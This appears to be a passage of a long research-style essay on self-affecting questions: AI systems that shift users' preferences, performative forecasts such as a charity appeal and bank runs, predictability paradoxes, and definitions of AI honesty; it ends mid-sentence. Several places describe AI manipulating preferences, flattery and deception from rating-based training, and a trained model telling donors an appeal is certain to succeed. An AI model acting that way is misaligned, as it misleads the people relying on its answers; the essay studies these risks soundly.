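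Planning over a shorter period does not always solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot go back after changing. They prove that the real-time rule favors causing the change if the AI plans far enough ahead and the average long-run score after the change is higher than the best available without it. Shorter plans can remove this incentive, but they miss delayed harms. Clickbait pleases a user now and disillusions them later, so a system that considers only the next step rates it best.

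The idealized-judge standard is a form of privileged reward, the category where Carroll and colleagues also put coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). They see nothing wrong with using privileged reward if the chosen preferences lead to good behavior, but choosing those preferences is hard. Their model also excludes cognitive states that the person could not actually reach, which would usually include being fully informed.

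Eight rules and some toy examples are not enough to show that no rule can work, and Carroll and colleagues do not claim that they are. But they also offer a more general argument. The numbers that describe Bob could equally describe a case where the influence seems desirable, such as an AI giving a child piano lessons that she hates at first and later loves. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat both cases the same way. To allow the lessons and forbid the conspiracy theories, it needs information about how the AI changes people or whether they object to being changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly express a preference about moving from one set of preferences to another.

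Answering "What do I want?" can change what the asker wants. If a system tells the beekeeper, "You really want the handbook," he may come to want it. A developer who then asked him whether the answer was right would be using something like final reward, and would count successful persuasion as accuracy. Carroll and colleagues see a similar danger in the standard training of language models on human ratings, because people judge an answer after reading it. They suggest that this may help explain flattery and deception. An answer that specifies the time, such as "When you asked, you preferred the encyclopedia," addresses the literal question but not what he should prefer.

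### "Would endorse on reflection"

A modest version of the informed judge is already in use. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. It allows users to rely on the model in ways that they "would endorse on reflection". For instance, a user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said that they want to improve their skills.

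This test requires the person to stop and think, not to have learned everything the model knows, so the objections about impossible informed selves have little force against it. Askell and colleagues also limit how far the model may depart from what people say, by warning it against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and telling it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, the model can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. Similarly, it would recommend the handbook to the beekeeper and still help him with the encyclopedia.

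The document defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that someone has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. Read too literally, the second condition invites the conditional fallacy, because a person who understands what is happening no longer has the false belief. Suppose friends are planning a surprise party for a woman. If she knew about it, she could no longer be surprised, so it makes little sense to ask whether she would then agree to be fooled. The useful question is whether, knowing about the party, she would be happy for her uninformed self not to know.

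"On reflection" also leaves open when the person reflects. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Askell and colleagues say that later instructions generally take precedence, but not always, because a user may set up a game that determines how the model should respond to later messages. The general rule favors ordering the food, but Alice's original request was also about how to treat later messages, so the exception favors refusing.

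## "Will the appeal reach its target?": a forecast that moves the outcome

An AI system that tells the beekeeper which book he wants may change what he wants. A forecast can also change events outside the asker's mind, if the people who cause those events hear it. The question is then *self-affecting*, because giving the answer influences the fact it is about. Machine-learning researchers call such predictions *performative*.

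Suppose a charity is raising money to repair a village hall. The organisers ask an AI system, "Will the appeal reach its target?", and plan to publish the answer as a probability. If nobody publishes a forecast, the appeal has a 40 per cent chance of success. But donors prefer to back an appeal that looks likely to succeed, so a published forecast of p makes the chance

R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

A rule like R, which gives the chance of the outcome for each forecast that could be announced, is a *response function*.

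| Published forecast | Chance of success once published |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 |

A forecast of 0.4 is correct as long as the charity keeps it private. If the charity publishes 0.4, the chance rises to 0.5 and the forecast is too low. Publishing 0.5 instead raises the chance to 0.55, so that forecast is also too low. A published forecast p is accurate only if p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6. A forecast with this property is a *fixed point* of the response function.

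The forecast that would help the charity most is inaccurate. Publishing a forecast of 1 would raise the chance of success to 0.8, but the charity would be telling donors that success was certain when it wasn't. A forecast below 0.2 would put donors off and make the appeal less likely to succeed than if the charity had published nothing.

### What the informed judge would have to know

Under the idealized-judge standard, the verdict on the appeal depends on whether the informed judge has learned the published answer.

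Suppose she knows all about the donors and the accounts but nothing about any announcement, and she gives the appeal a 0.4 probability of reaching its target. That is correct if nobody publishes a forecast, but that condition will no longer hold once the organisers publish hers.

Suppose instead that she also knows the announcement. If the charity has already decided to publish 0.4, she says 0.5, and if it has decided to publish 1, she says 0.8. Both answers are accurate, but each is based on a forecast someone else chose. If the charity is going to publish *her* answer, the announcement isn't fixed until she chooses it, so she has no single chance to report before then, even if she knows the whole table.

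If we also required her answer to be accurate once published, she would have to say 0.6. But that would add to the original standard, which concerns only what she would say after learning the relevant facts. The chance of success is not one of those facts until somebody decides what to announce.

The repairs that worked for questions about belief help little here. The advisor reading fails because the actual asker's situation doesn't yet include an answer. Dating the answer fails too, because the organisers want to know how the appeal will end, not how it stood when they asked. The system could privately give them the whole response function: "0.4 if you publish nothing, and 0.3 + 0.5p if you publish p." That would be true whatever they did next, but they would still have to decide what to tell the donors.

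### From a bank run to an election forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that any forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity, and so change the outcome it was meant to predict. He thought this problem affected predictions about society in general.

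The best-known example comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes the imaginary Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton points out that this doesn't happen in astronomy, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote he names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which makes itself false by changing how people behave. The forecast that prompts the vault's owner to send a guard is an example.

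Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Black workers, shut out of most jobs by the unions, then took the jobs that employers offered during strikes, and the unionists saw this as proof that they had been right. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had begun to admit Black members. He called the general result a "reign of error", because the person who made the prediction can always point to what happened afterwards as proof.

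Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false. The rumour fits this definition because it was about the bank's condition at the time, when the bank was solvent. A published forecast of 0.6 for the appeal falls outside the definition because it was never false. The appeal would have had a lower chance without the forecast, but 0.6 is its chance once donors have read the forecast.

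Six years later three social scientists offered a more hopeful view. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished *private* predictions, which have no effect on events, from *public* ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Their main example was the price of a commodity. Suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, so a published forecast changes supply and hence the price. In the same year Herbert Simon, who said he had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek, considered election forecasts. Some voters may move to the side that a forecast puts ahead (the bandwagon effect), and others to the side it puts behind (the underdog effect).

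All three concluded that an accurate public forecast exists under fairly mild conditions. According to Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), Grunberg and Modigliani took this to mean that the major difficulties in predicting social events are those that private predictions already face.

### Why there is an accurate forecast to find

The argument needs two assumptions. The outcome must lie within fixed limits, as a probability does, and the response function must be *continuous*, which means that the chance never jumps as the forecast gradually changes. For a single probability the proof is short:

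1. Let the gap be R(p) − p, the chance after publication minus the published forecast.
2. At p = 0 the gap cannot be negative, because no chance is below 0.
3. At p = 1 the gap cannot be positive, because no chance is above 1.
4. As p moves from 0 to 1, the gap changes without jumping, so it must be exactly zero somewhere.
5. Where the gap is zero, R(p) = p, and the published forecast is accurate.

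For the appeal, the gap starts at 0.3, passes through zero at 0.6 and ends at −0.2. Simon illustrated this with a picture that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce. It shows a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal.

A forecast may also consist of several numbers, such as the vote shares of four candidates. The same conclusion then follows from *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*: if f is a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself, then f(x) = x for at least one x in the set. ("Convex" means that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it.) The possible vote shares form such a set, and f takes each announced forecast to the vote shares that would follow.

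Continuity is a real restriction. Suppose a large foundation will help the appeal only if the published forecast is below 0.7, and its help adds 20 points to the chance of success. No forecast is then accurate, because the chance drops suddenly at 0.7. Any forecast below 0.7 is too low because the foundation helps, and any forecast of 0.7 or more is too high because it doesn't. Schools use similar thresholds. Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that counsellors often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics consider continuous reactions so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 result rarely applies.

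That seems too pessimistic where the jumps are small. Votes come in whole numbers, so no vote share moves quite continuously. But if the true response stays within a tenth of a percentage point of some continuous curve, a forecast at the curve's fixed point will be off by at most that much. A large drop, like the one at the foundation's threshold, is a more serious problem.

A forecast that reveals information as well as changing behaviour raises a separate difficulty. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a general model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

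### What the forecaster has to know about the audience

A forecaster cannot work out an accurate forecast just from a proof that one exists. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the forecast.

A mistake about the forecast's own influence can make a large difference. Suppose only half as many donors pay attention to the charity's forecast, so that publishing it has half the effect. The chance of success is then 0.35 + 0.25p, and the only accurate forecast is about 0.47. If a system overestimated its influence and announced 0.6, the appeal would have a 50 per cent chance of success. The forecast would be ten percentage points too high even if the system understood the charity perfectly.

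*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) examines what a forecaster should do when someone will use the forecast to make a decision that could affect the outcome. If the forecaster knows exactly how the decision-maker will react, they can fully correct for the reaction. Otherwise they face a trade-off, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is generally biased.

Suppose the appeal's chance of success is 0.3 + bp, where p is the published forecast and b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Since b averages 0.5, a forecaster who publishes 0.6 expects the resulting chance to be 0.6. But the actual chance will be either 0.42 or 0.78, so the forecast will be off by 18 percentage points. A lower forecast reduces the effect of the uncertainty about b. Publishing about 0.44 minimises the average squared gap between the forecast and the resulting chance, but the forecaster would then expect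 that chance to be about 0.52. The forecaster therefore has to choose between minimising this error and publishing a figure they believe.

A forecaster who makes many similar forecasts can learn how people react. Perdomo proves that this works even when the response function jumps, if the forecaster may choose partly at random between forecasts. The average error then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases. A charity raising money for one village hall can't learn this way because it has only one case.

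The effect of a real forecast is hard to measure because each audience hears only one. An exception is a dropout warning system in Wisconsin's public schools, which predicts how likely each pupil is to graduate. Schools can use the predictions to decide whom to help. Perdomo and three colleagues evaluated the system in *Difficult lessons on social prediction from Wisconsin public schools* (2023), using nearly a decade of data. To estimate the warnings' effect, they compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off between risk labels, because such pupils are much alike apart from the label.

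The system ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. It may also have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. So the response function here seems fairly flat, and a forecaster who ignored it would lose little accuracy. This is disappointing for the schools, because the warnings are meant to prevent the dropouts they predict. If the warnings had worked very well, many of the pupils they identified would have graduated, and the system would have looked much less accurate.

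### One bank and three accurate forecasts

The appeal has a single accurate forecast, but nothing in the 1954 argument guarantees that there will be only one. Suppose a newspaper asks an AI system how likely a certain bank is to fail this month, and prints the answer. If the printed figure p is below 0.3, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 0.05. If it is above 0.7, most of them rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 0.95. Between those figures the chance rises in a straight line:

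R(p) = 0.05 + 2.25(p − 0.3)

Three forecasts turn out to be accurate:

- Printing 0.05 keeps depositors calm, and the chance of failure is 0.05.
- Printing 0.5 makes the chance 0.05 + 2.25 × 0.2, which is 0.5.
- Printing 0.95 starts a run, and the chance is 0.95.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a smooth curve. A newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would be accurate if announced.

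The system can't use accuracy to choose between the three forecasts, because each is exactly right if the newspaper prints it. Better information about the bank's loans or how nervous the depositors are wouldn't help, since the system already has the response function, which is what allows all three forecasts to be right. A good track record wouldn't help either. If the newspaper printed 0.95 for a hundred banks like this one, about 95 would fail. If it printed 0.05, about 95 would survive. In both cases the editor could truthfully say that the forecasts had been excellent, unlike the false prophecies in Merton's "reign of error".

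The middle forecast is sensitive to small misreadings. If depositors read 0.5 as 0.52, the chance of failure becomes 0.545, so the forecast is off by more than the misreading. Near the other two fixed points, a small misreading has no effect. This is a good reason not to rely on 0.5, but the forecaster still has to choose between a forecast that will probably lead the bank to survive and one that will probably lead it to fail.

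Whether a question has several accurate answers depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. For the appeal, raising the forecast by ten points raises the chance of reaching the target by only five. When the change in the outcome's probability is always smaller than the change in the forecast by at least some fixed proportion, exactly one forecast is accurate. If two were accurate, moving from one to the other would change the probability by as much as it changed the forecast. This guarantee does not apply to the bank, because in the middle of its range, raising the forecast by ten points raises the chance of failure by 22.5 points.

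The direction of the reaction also matters. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect everyone else to use it are hermits. If hermits dominate, a higher traffic forecast leads to less traffic, so a continuous response function slopes down and can cross the diagonal only once. In his model, which also lets people revise their expectations after each mistake, hermits make a correct public forecast possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

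Economists met the same problem on a larger scale. The 1954 papers influenced John Muth's 1961 work on *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's expectations agree with what the economic model predicts. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* recounts that related ideas resurfaced in the 1980s in work on "sunspot" equilibria. In these models, an event with no economic importance can affect the economy because people expect it to. Expectations are correct in every equilibrium, so their correctness does not determine which equilibrium occurs.

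### Who chooses the outcome

Most people would tell the newspaper to print 0.05, which is sensible because the forecast is accurate and the bank probably survives. But 0.95 would also be accurate, and the reason to prefer 0.05 is that bank failures are bad. The asker didn't make that judgment by asking how likely a failure was, and someone who had bet on the bank's collapse would prefer 0.95.

Choosing between accurate forecasts is more uncomfortable in an election. If the bandwagon effect is strong enough, there may be one accurate forecast in which the first candidate wins and another in which the second does. In that case, even a scrupulously accurate forecaster would decide who governs by choosing which one to publish. Refusing to publish would leave the decision to the voters, but the person who asked would get no answer.

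*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers what could happen if the model makes the choice. Suppose investors use a model's forecasts of share prices and the model takes this into account. It might predict a fall that happens only because investors read the forecast and sell. People might refuse to act on forecasts of disaster, but the paper argues that this would only favour fixed points that *look* good to those reading the forecast, who may be poor judges of a complicated future. Even an outcome that looks bad may come about if each person has a reason to contribute to it. A depositor who reads that her bank has a 95 per cent chance of failing is wise to withdraw her savings, although all the depositors would be better off if nobody did.

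Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a cautious policy of using models that report fixed points only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. The appeal would probably qualify, but the bank would not. Applying this policy requires knowing roughly how the audience will respond, and the researchers assume that the person asking does not know the response function. Still, it may be enough to know that reactions are weak, as in Wisconsin, without knowing exactly how weak.

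### Honesty when the answer changes the odds

Perhaps an AI system could avoid all this by simply saying what it believes. For Friedl and colleagues, an honest answer gives the value the agent considers most probable. In symbols, y is an honest answer to a question about a variable Y if, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | pa) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | pa)

Here pa stands for everything the agent observes when it answers, and the probabilities come from the agent's model of the world. The definition concerns plain assertions, so the agent must answer the charity "yes" or "no" instead of giving a number.

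Suppose donors treat "yes" as a forecast of 1 and "no" as a forecast of 0. The chance of success is then 0.8 after a "yes" and 0.3 after a "no". Let q be the probability that the agent's policy leads it to say "yes". Before it answers, the chance of success is

0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q

If the agent's policy is always to say "yes", the chance is 0.8, success is the more probable result, and "yes" is honest. If its policy is always to say "no", the chance is 0.3, failure is more probable, and "no" is honest. The agent has the same evidence about the charity in both cases. The honest answer changes because the agent's own habits are part of what determines the probability. (The switch comes at q = 0.4.)

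In a causal influence diagram, the model supplies probabilities for everything except the agent's decisions, and the agent's policy supplies those. In the paper's appendix, Friedl and colleagues note that the policy does not affect the probabilities of variables that are not downstream of a decision, and they leave it out of their notation for those variables. Their definition of honesty also leaves out the policy but is not limited to such variables. The result of the appeal is downstream of the answer, so the probability in the definition has no value until someone specifies the policy.

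The appendix includes an assumption that excludes many self-affecting questions, but it applies only to some of the theorems, not to the definition. It assumes that a task is *unmediated*, meaning that nothing is both an effect of the agent's answer and a cause of its reward. The appeal breaks this condition if an evaluator grades the answer after seeing the result, because the answer affects the donations and the donations affect the grade. Friedl and colleagues apply the assumption to three results, including the theorem that honesty and truthfulness coincide for sufficiently capable agents with enough information. They cite work that partly extends one of these results to mediated tasks.

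Even for those theorems, the formal condition excludes less than the informal description of it, that the agent's decision influences nothing in its environment except its reward. Suppose the evaluator grades the answer on the day it is given, using only last year's accounts, and the appeal's result never affects the agent's reward. The task then counts as unmediated, however much the answer sways donors. To exclude all self-affecting questions, the condition would have to require that the answer not influence the variable it is about.

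Making the probability depend on the answer as well as the evidence would extend the definition to these questions. "Yes" would then be honest if success is the most probable result *given that the agent says "yes"*. Oesterheld and colleagues apply the corresponding standard to numerical forecasts, by which an expert's forecast should equal what the expert believes, assuming they have made that forecast. This gives the correct forecast for the appeal, 0.6. But if the agent can say only "yes" or "no", both answers about the appeal count as honest, because each makes the result it predicts the more probable one, and neither answer to the vault owner's question about tonight's guard does. Under the amended definition, an agent can honestly tell the charity "no" and reduce the village's chance of a repaired hall from 80 per cent to 30.

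## "What will I choose?": a prediction told to the person it is about

A hotel guest choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast asks an AI system, "Which will I choose?" The system has enough information about him to predict that he will choose porridge if nobody tells him a prediction. But he hates being predictable, and when anyone tells him what he will do, he does the other thing.

| What the guest hears | What he eats |
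|---|---|
| Nothing | Porridge |
| "You will have porridge" | Prunes |
| "You will have prunes" | Porridge |

An observer who writes "porridge" on a slip of paper and keeps it hidden will be right. But either prediction becomes false once the guest hears it, and knowing him better wouldn't help. His question differs in this way from the charity's appeal, which had a forecast that stayed accurate after publication.

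"What will I choose?" is a question about the asker's own mind, and hearing the answer changes the fact, so the earlier repairs help little. On the advisor reading, the informed judge says that the actual guest will have porridge, which is correct only until someone tells the guest. Dating the answer ("When you asked, you were going to have porridge") fails as it did for the appeal, because the guest wants to know what he will eat.

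### Why a probability does not help

A forecaster who can't give a definite answer can usually give a probability. Suppose, though, that the guest has porridge whenever he hears that porridge is less than 50 per cent likely, and prunes otherwise. If p is the announced probability of porridge, the response function is

R(p) = 1 if p < 0.5
R(p) = 0 if p ≥ 0.5

He is certain to have porridge if told a forecast below 0.5, and certain not to if told one of 0.5 or more. As with the foundation's threshold, this jump leaves no fixed point, and here even the best forecast, 0.5, is off by 50 percentage points.

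The philosopher Michael Scriven also thought that probabilities would not help. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes someone who is told that he will pick from a certain group of options r per cent of the time, and so picks from it 100 − r per cent of the time. A predictor who says "50 per cent" will still be right. To defeat every forecast, the person must make the rate at which he picks from the group jump at some point as the forecast rises.

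Scriven does use a jump against Herbert Simon's result about election forecasts. Suppose a candidate would win 55 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but 8 voters in 100 desert him as soon as a forecast puts him above 50. A forecast that he will win leaves him with 47 per cent, and a forecast that he won't leaves him with 55, so no forecast is right. If only 3 in 100 desert him, a forecast of 52 per cent is accurate. Similarly, if the guest tossed a coin on hearing "50 per cent", that forecast would be accurate. Whether a true answer exists depends on how the audience reacts to the forecast, not on the forecaster's skill.

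### MacKay's argument about the brain

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who became a neuroscientist, thought that something similar was true of everyone, contrary or not. According to Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, the idea came to MacKay in the early 1950s, when he imagined a person using an instrument to inspect their own brain. He published the argument in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960), and gave a plainer version in a talk, *Man as a Mechanism* (1960). It runs roughly as follows:

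1. Suppose that physical laws fix everything that happens in a man's brain, and that a scientist can observe all of it and calculate what he will do.
2. The scientist writes down a description of the brain, and considers showing it to him.
3. If the description concerns his breathing, reading it may excite him and change his breathing. The scientist can allow for this and write a description that will be correct once he has read it.
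4. If it concerns the part of the brain that will store his belief in the description, the scientist can't allow for the effect. The brain would already have to be in the state that the description is about to produce.
5. So the man would be wrong to believe the description, although onlookers who keep it from him would be right to.

MacKay was right that the correct description of a person can depend on whether that person believes it. The same is true of the blindspots discussed earlier. He further concluded that the onlookers' prediction is not strictly "true", because he held that anyone would be right to believe a truth. The prediction is valid for the onlookers but "logically indeterminate" for the man until he has chosen. MacKay also concluded that the man is right to regard his decision as open and himself as responsible for it, even if physics has fixed the outcome.

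Step 4 is already too strong. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, objects that a prediction can take its own effects into account and stay true when told. Coghill's example, also about breakfast, is that if an observer told him he was about to have a full English without beans, he would believe it and it would be true, because he would never have beans with it. MacKay considered predictions that come true if the person believes them. He agreed that the person would be correct to believe such a prediction, but said they would not be *incorrect* to disbelieve it, since disbelieving it would make it false. The philosopher William Hasker replied that no prediction could pass MacKay's test on these terms, so it was uninformative that none did.

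Fink seems too optimistic in the other direction. He suggests that a sufficiently powerful algorithm might be able to make a prediction that accounts for its own effects. No algorithm can do this for the contrary guest, because any prediction the guest is told will turn out to be false.

Other critics attacked the idea that a prediction could be true for some people and not for others. C. J. F. Williams insisted that what is true for anybody is true for everybody, and compared MacKay's case with "S is mistaken in thinking *p*", which is a blindspot for S. John Watkins proposed putting the conditions into the prediction, as in "If nobody tells him, he will have porridge." Everyone can believe that, including the guest. MacKay didn't accept the amendment, but he gave up most of what "indeterminate" seemed to imply. He conceded that the man has no reason to deny that distant observers hold a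 correct prediction about him, and that the man would be deluding himself if he thought he could falsify their secret expectations.

In a shorter article, *Behind the eye* (2023), Coghill makes a related objection about necessity. The scientist is entitled to say only that *if* the brain is in state B, the man will do A, and everyone, including the man, should believe that conditional. MacKay instead treats A itself as what the scientist considers inevitable, and then points out that A is not inevitable for the man. Coghill thinks a revised argument can still secure freedom, because the prediction fails in a possible world where the man hears it. This is a weak requirement for freedom, since very few physical events happen in every possible world.

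The inference from unpredictability to freedom looks weak. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, point out that a simple machine can be built to defy predictions, and nobody would call it free. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, likewise denies that such cases show that determinism is compatible with free will. A person can also be both free and predictable. If someone predicts that I will help my neighbour mend a shed, and I see no reason not to, the prediction doesn't make my choice any less free.

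### A chooser who works out the prediction

The guest might defy even a prediction that nobody has told him, if he can work it out for himself. Scriven thought that this made some choices impossible to predict at all, even by someone who keeps the prediction secret.

His argument requires a chooser who can choose any of at least two options, and who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about getting the best option rather than the worst. The chooser must also know what information the predictor has and be able to work out what it implies before he has to choose. Suppose the information correctly implies that the chooser will have porridge. He draws the same conclusion and has prunes instead, which contradicts the assumption that the prediction was correct. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none.

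Knowing that the chooser always does the opposite of what is predicted doesn't always make him perfectly predictable. Scriven points out that ruling out the porridge reveals very little about his choice if the menu has twenty dishes. If it has only two, a bystander who knows what the predictor will say can work out what he will choose. The bystander's prediction fails only if the chooser also wants to defy the bystander and knows what the bystander knows. Even then he can't defy everybody, because if one observer predicts porridge and another predicts prunes, one of them will be right.

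Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied in 1966 that the proof relies on a hidden assumption. The predictor has to calculate what the chooser will do, and that includes the chooser's own calculations. The chooser has to reproduce the predictor's calculations, which include the chooser's. Scriven needs both of them to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. Without it, the contest can go two ways:

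- The predictor finishes and the chooser doesn't. The chooser never discovers the prediction, and it comes true.
- The predictor doesn't finish, and has to guess.

For any given chooser, a predictor with enough computing power could beat it, and for any given predictor, a chooser with enough computing power could beat it. It doesn't follow that a predictor and a chooser could each have enough to beat the other, just as for every number there is a larger one, but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

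One objection is that the chooser could put off breakfast for as long as the calculation took. Lewis and Richardson answer that a predictor might then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, which would make the Compatibility Premise true. If the premise were false, both would have to calculate for ever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

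I find nothing in Scriven's paper that meets this.

But the reply does not help a system that has to tell the guest himself what he will order. A large computer could easily calculate faster than he can while it kept its prediction secret, but once it tells him, he can prove it wrong without any calculation by ordering the other dish.

### A machine with two lights

More recent work replaces the stubborn human with a device. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a box that turns on a green light when it is fed the prediction "red" and a red light when it is fed "green". If the laws of nature are deterministic, a predictor should never be wrong if it knows those laws and the complete state of the universe at some past moment, and can calculate without limit. But it can't correctly predict which light will turn on if it has to feed its prediction into a working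 box.

Rummens and Cuypers explain this by counting equations. Let U₀ be the state of the universe at the start, P the prediction that the predictor prints, and A what the box then does:

P = g(U₀)
A = h(U₀)
P = A

The laws of nature, written here as g and h, determine both P and A. The third equation holds only if the prediction is correct, and nothing guarantees that it is. An observer outside the universe avoids this problem because its prediction is a separate quantity that affects nothing, so it can be set equal to A.

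When the action depends on the prediction, the equations reduce to P = f(P), so any solution is a fixed point of f. For the box, f gives the opposite of the prediction, so there is no solution. Rummens and Cuypers expect such equations to be unsolvable in general. That seems too pessimistic when the prediction is a probability, given the 1954 results about continuous responses.

They also show that the predictor may be able to compute exactly what will happen even when nothing it could print would be true. Suppose it prints "red" whenever it can't find a consistent answer. The box will then turn on the green light, and the predictor can compute this. But if it printed "green", the box would turn on the red light instead.

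Dorst compares the box to Alan Turing's proof that no program can check, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. With such a checker, one could write a program that runs for ever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it won't. Dorst still asks what prevents the all-knowing predictor from existing alongside the box, and argues that the predictor could not know the laws of nature. On the view he defends, laws are patterns in the whole history of the universe, including its future. The case of an AI system predicting the guest's breakfast doesn't need this explanation. The system can know little physics and predict his choice correctly in private, yet have no prediction to give him that would be true once he heard it.

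### "Will you answer no to this question?"

A purely verbal puzzle has the same pattern. Suppose the system must answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" If it answers yes, it has not answered no, so its answer is false. If it answers no, it has done what it denied it would do, so that answer is false too. Dzhafarov, reviewing Syrakos's paper, similarly imagines a demon trying to predict whether it will move in an hour, while knowing that it can do the opposite of what it predicts. He calls this prediction problem a variant of the liar paradox.

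In the verbal puzzle, though, the answer is itself the fact in question. The result doesn't depend on temperament or machinery, so nobody needs evidence about how the system will react. The guest's contrariness, by contrast, could have been otherwise. Even with a contrary guest, a prediction could come true if he misheard it, heard it after ordering, or was too hungry to care. Changing the system's character or delaying its answer would not make its answer to the verbal question correct.

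Allowing more words may help. The system can truthfully reply "I shall not" if "answer no" means saying the word "no", but if it means giving a negative answer in any words, that reply is false too. A bystander can still correctly predict the system's answer, just as the silent observer can with the guest.

### What an honest system can say

Most people are not like the guest. If a system predicts that someone will do the same thing whether or not they hear the prediction, it can tell them what it is, but it needs a different reply for the guest.

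A scientist can correctly predict what a contrary person will choose by lying to him about the prediction. After MacKay's talk, a Major Hume, who came up with the example of porridge and prunes, suggested that a scientist could write down "prunes" and tell the man "porridge". The man would then choose prunes, as the scientist had written. MacKay replied that the scientist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he was told. A system that used this method would make very accurate private predictions, but it would lie to every contrary person who asked what they would choose.

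It could *decline* by saying, "Any prediction I gave you would turn out false." This is true, and it tells the guest that his reaction is the obstacle, but it doesn't tell him what he would have eaten. The wording matters because it can influence the choice without revealing a prediction. In Scriven's example, someone smirks and says that he knows what you are going to do about marrying that girl, which may provoke a contrary person into choosing at random.

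The system could *state the response function* by saying "If I tell you porridge, you will have prunes, and if I tell you prunes, you will have porridge." The guest learns how he reacts to predictions, which may be more useful to him than a prediction of one breakfast. He doesn't learn what he will have today, because the system has made neither prediction. Adding "and if I tell you nothing, you will have porridge" is risky, because he may take that as a prediction for this morning and order prunes. "If you hadn't asked, you would have had porridge" is safer, though he may react to that as well. A complete response function would also have to include what he does after hearing it. He might even resent the description and follow the next prediction just to make the description false.

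It could *tell a third party*, such as the waiter. This conveys the actual prediction, and the guest can read it after breakfast and agree that it was right. It stays accurate only if he doesn't find out beforehand, and people reveal predictions by acting on them. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent turns down a driver because he expects another accident. The driver understands why, takes more care, and has no accident. Similarly, if the waiter brings a bowl and a jug of hot milk before the guest has ordered, the guest will order the prunes. Telling the waiter also gives him an advantage over the guest, who asked the question but is the only person at breakfast who can't be told the answer.

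## A model trained on the effects of its own predictions

Developers choose how to score a model's forecasts, and training adjusts the model towards forecasts that score well. On self-affecting questions, the score depends partly on how the forecast changed the outcome, so the details of training matter more than usual. Repeatedly refitting a model to the latest outcomes will often make it accurate, but a model that learns which announcements score best may tell donors that the village hall appeal is certain to succeed.

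### Retraining until the forecast stops moving

Most work on this uses the framework from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gave the field its name. In one of the paper's examples, a bank judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, and let Z be a single case, such as an applicant's details together with what the applicant went on to do. Z is drawn from D(θ), the distribution that results when people use the model with parameters θ, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. The function D is called the *distribution map*. In the example of the appeal, the model's only parameter is the published forecast p, and success occurs with probability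 R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

A loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

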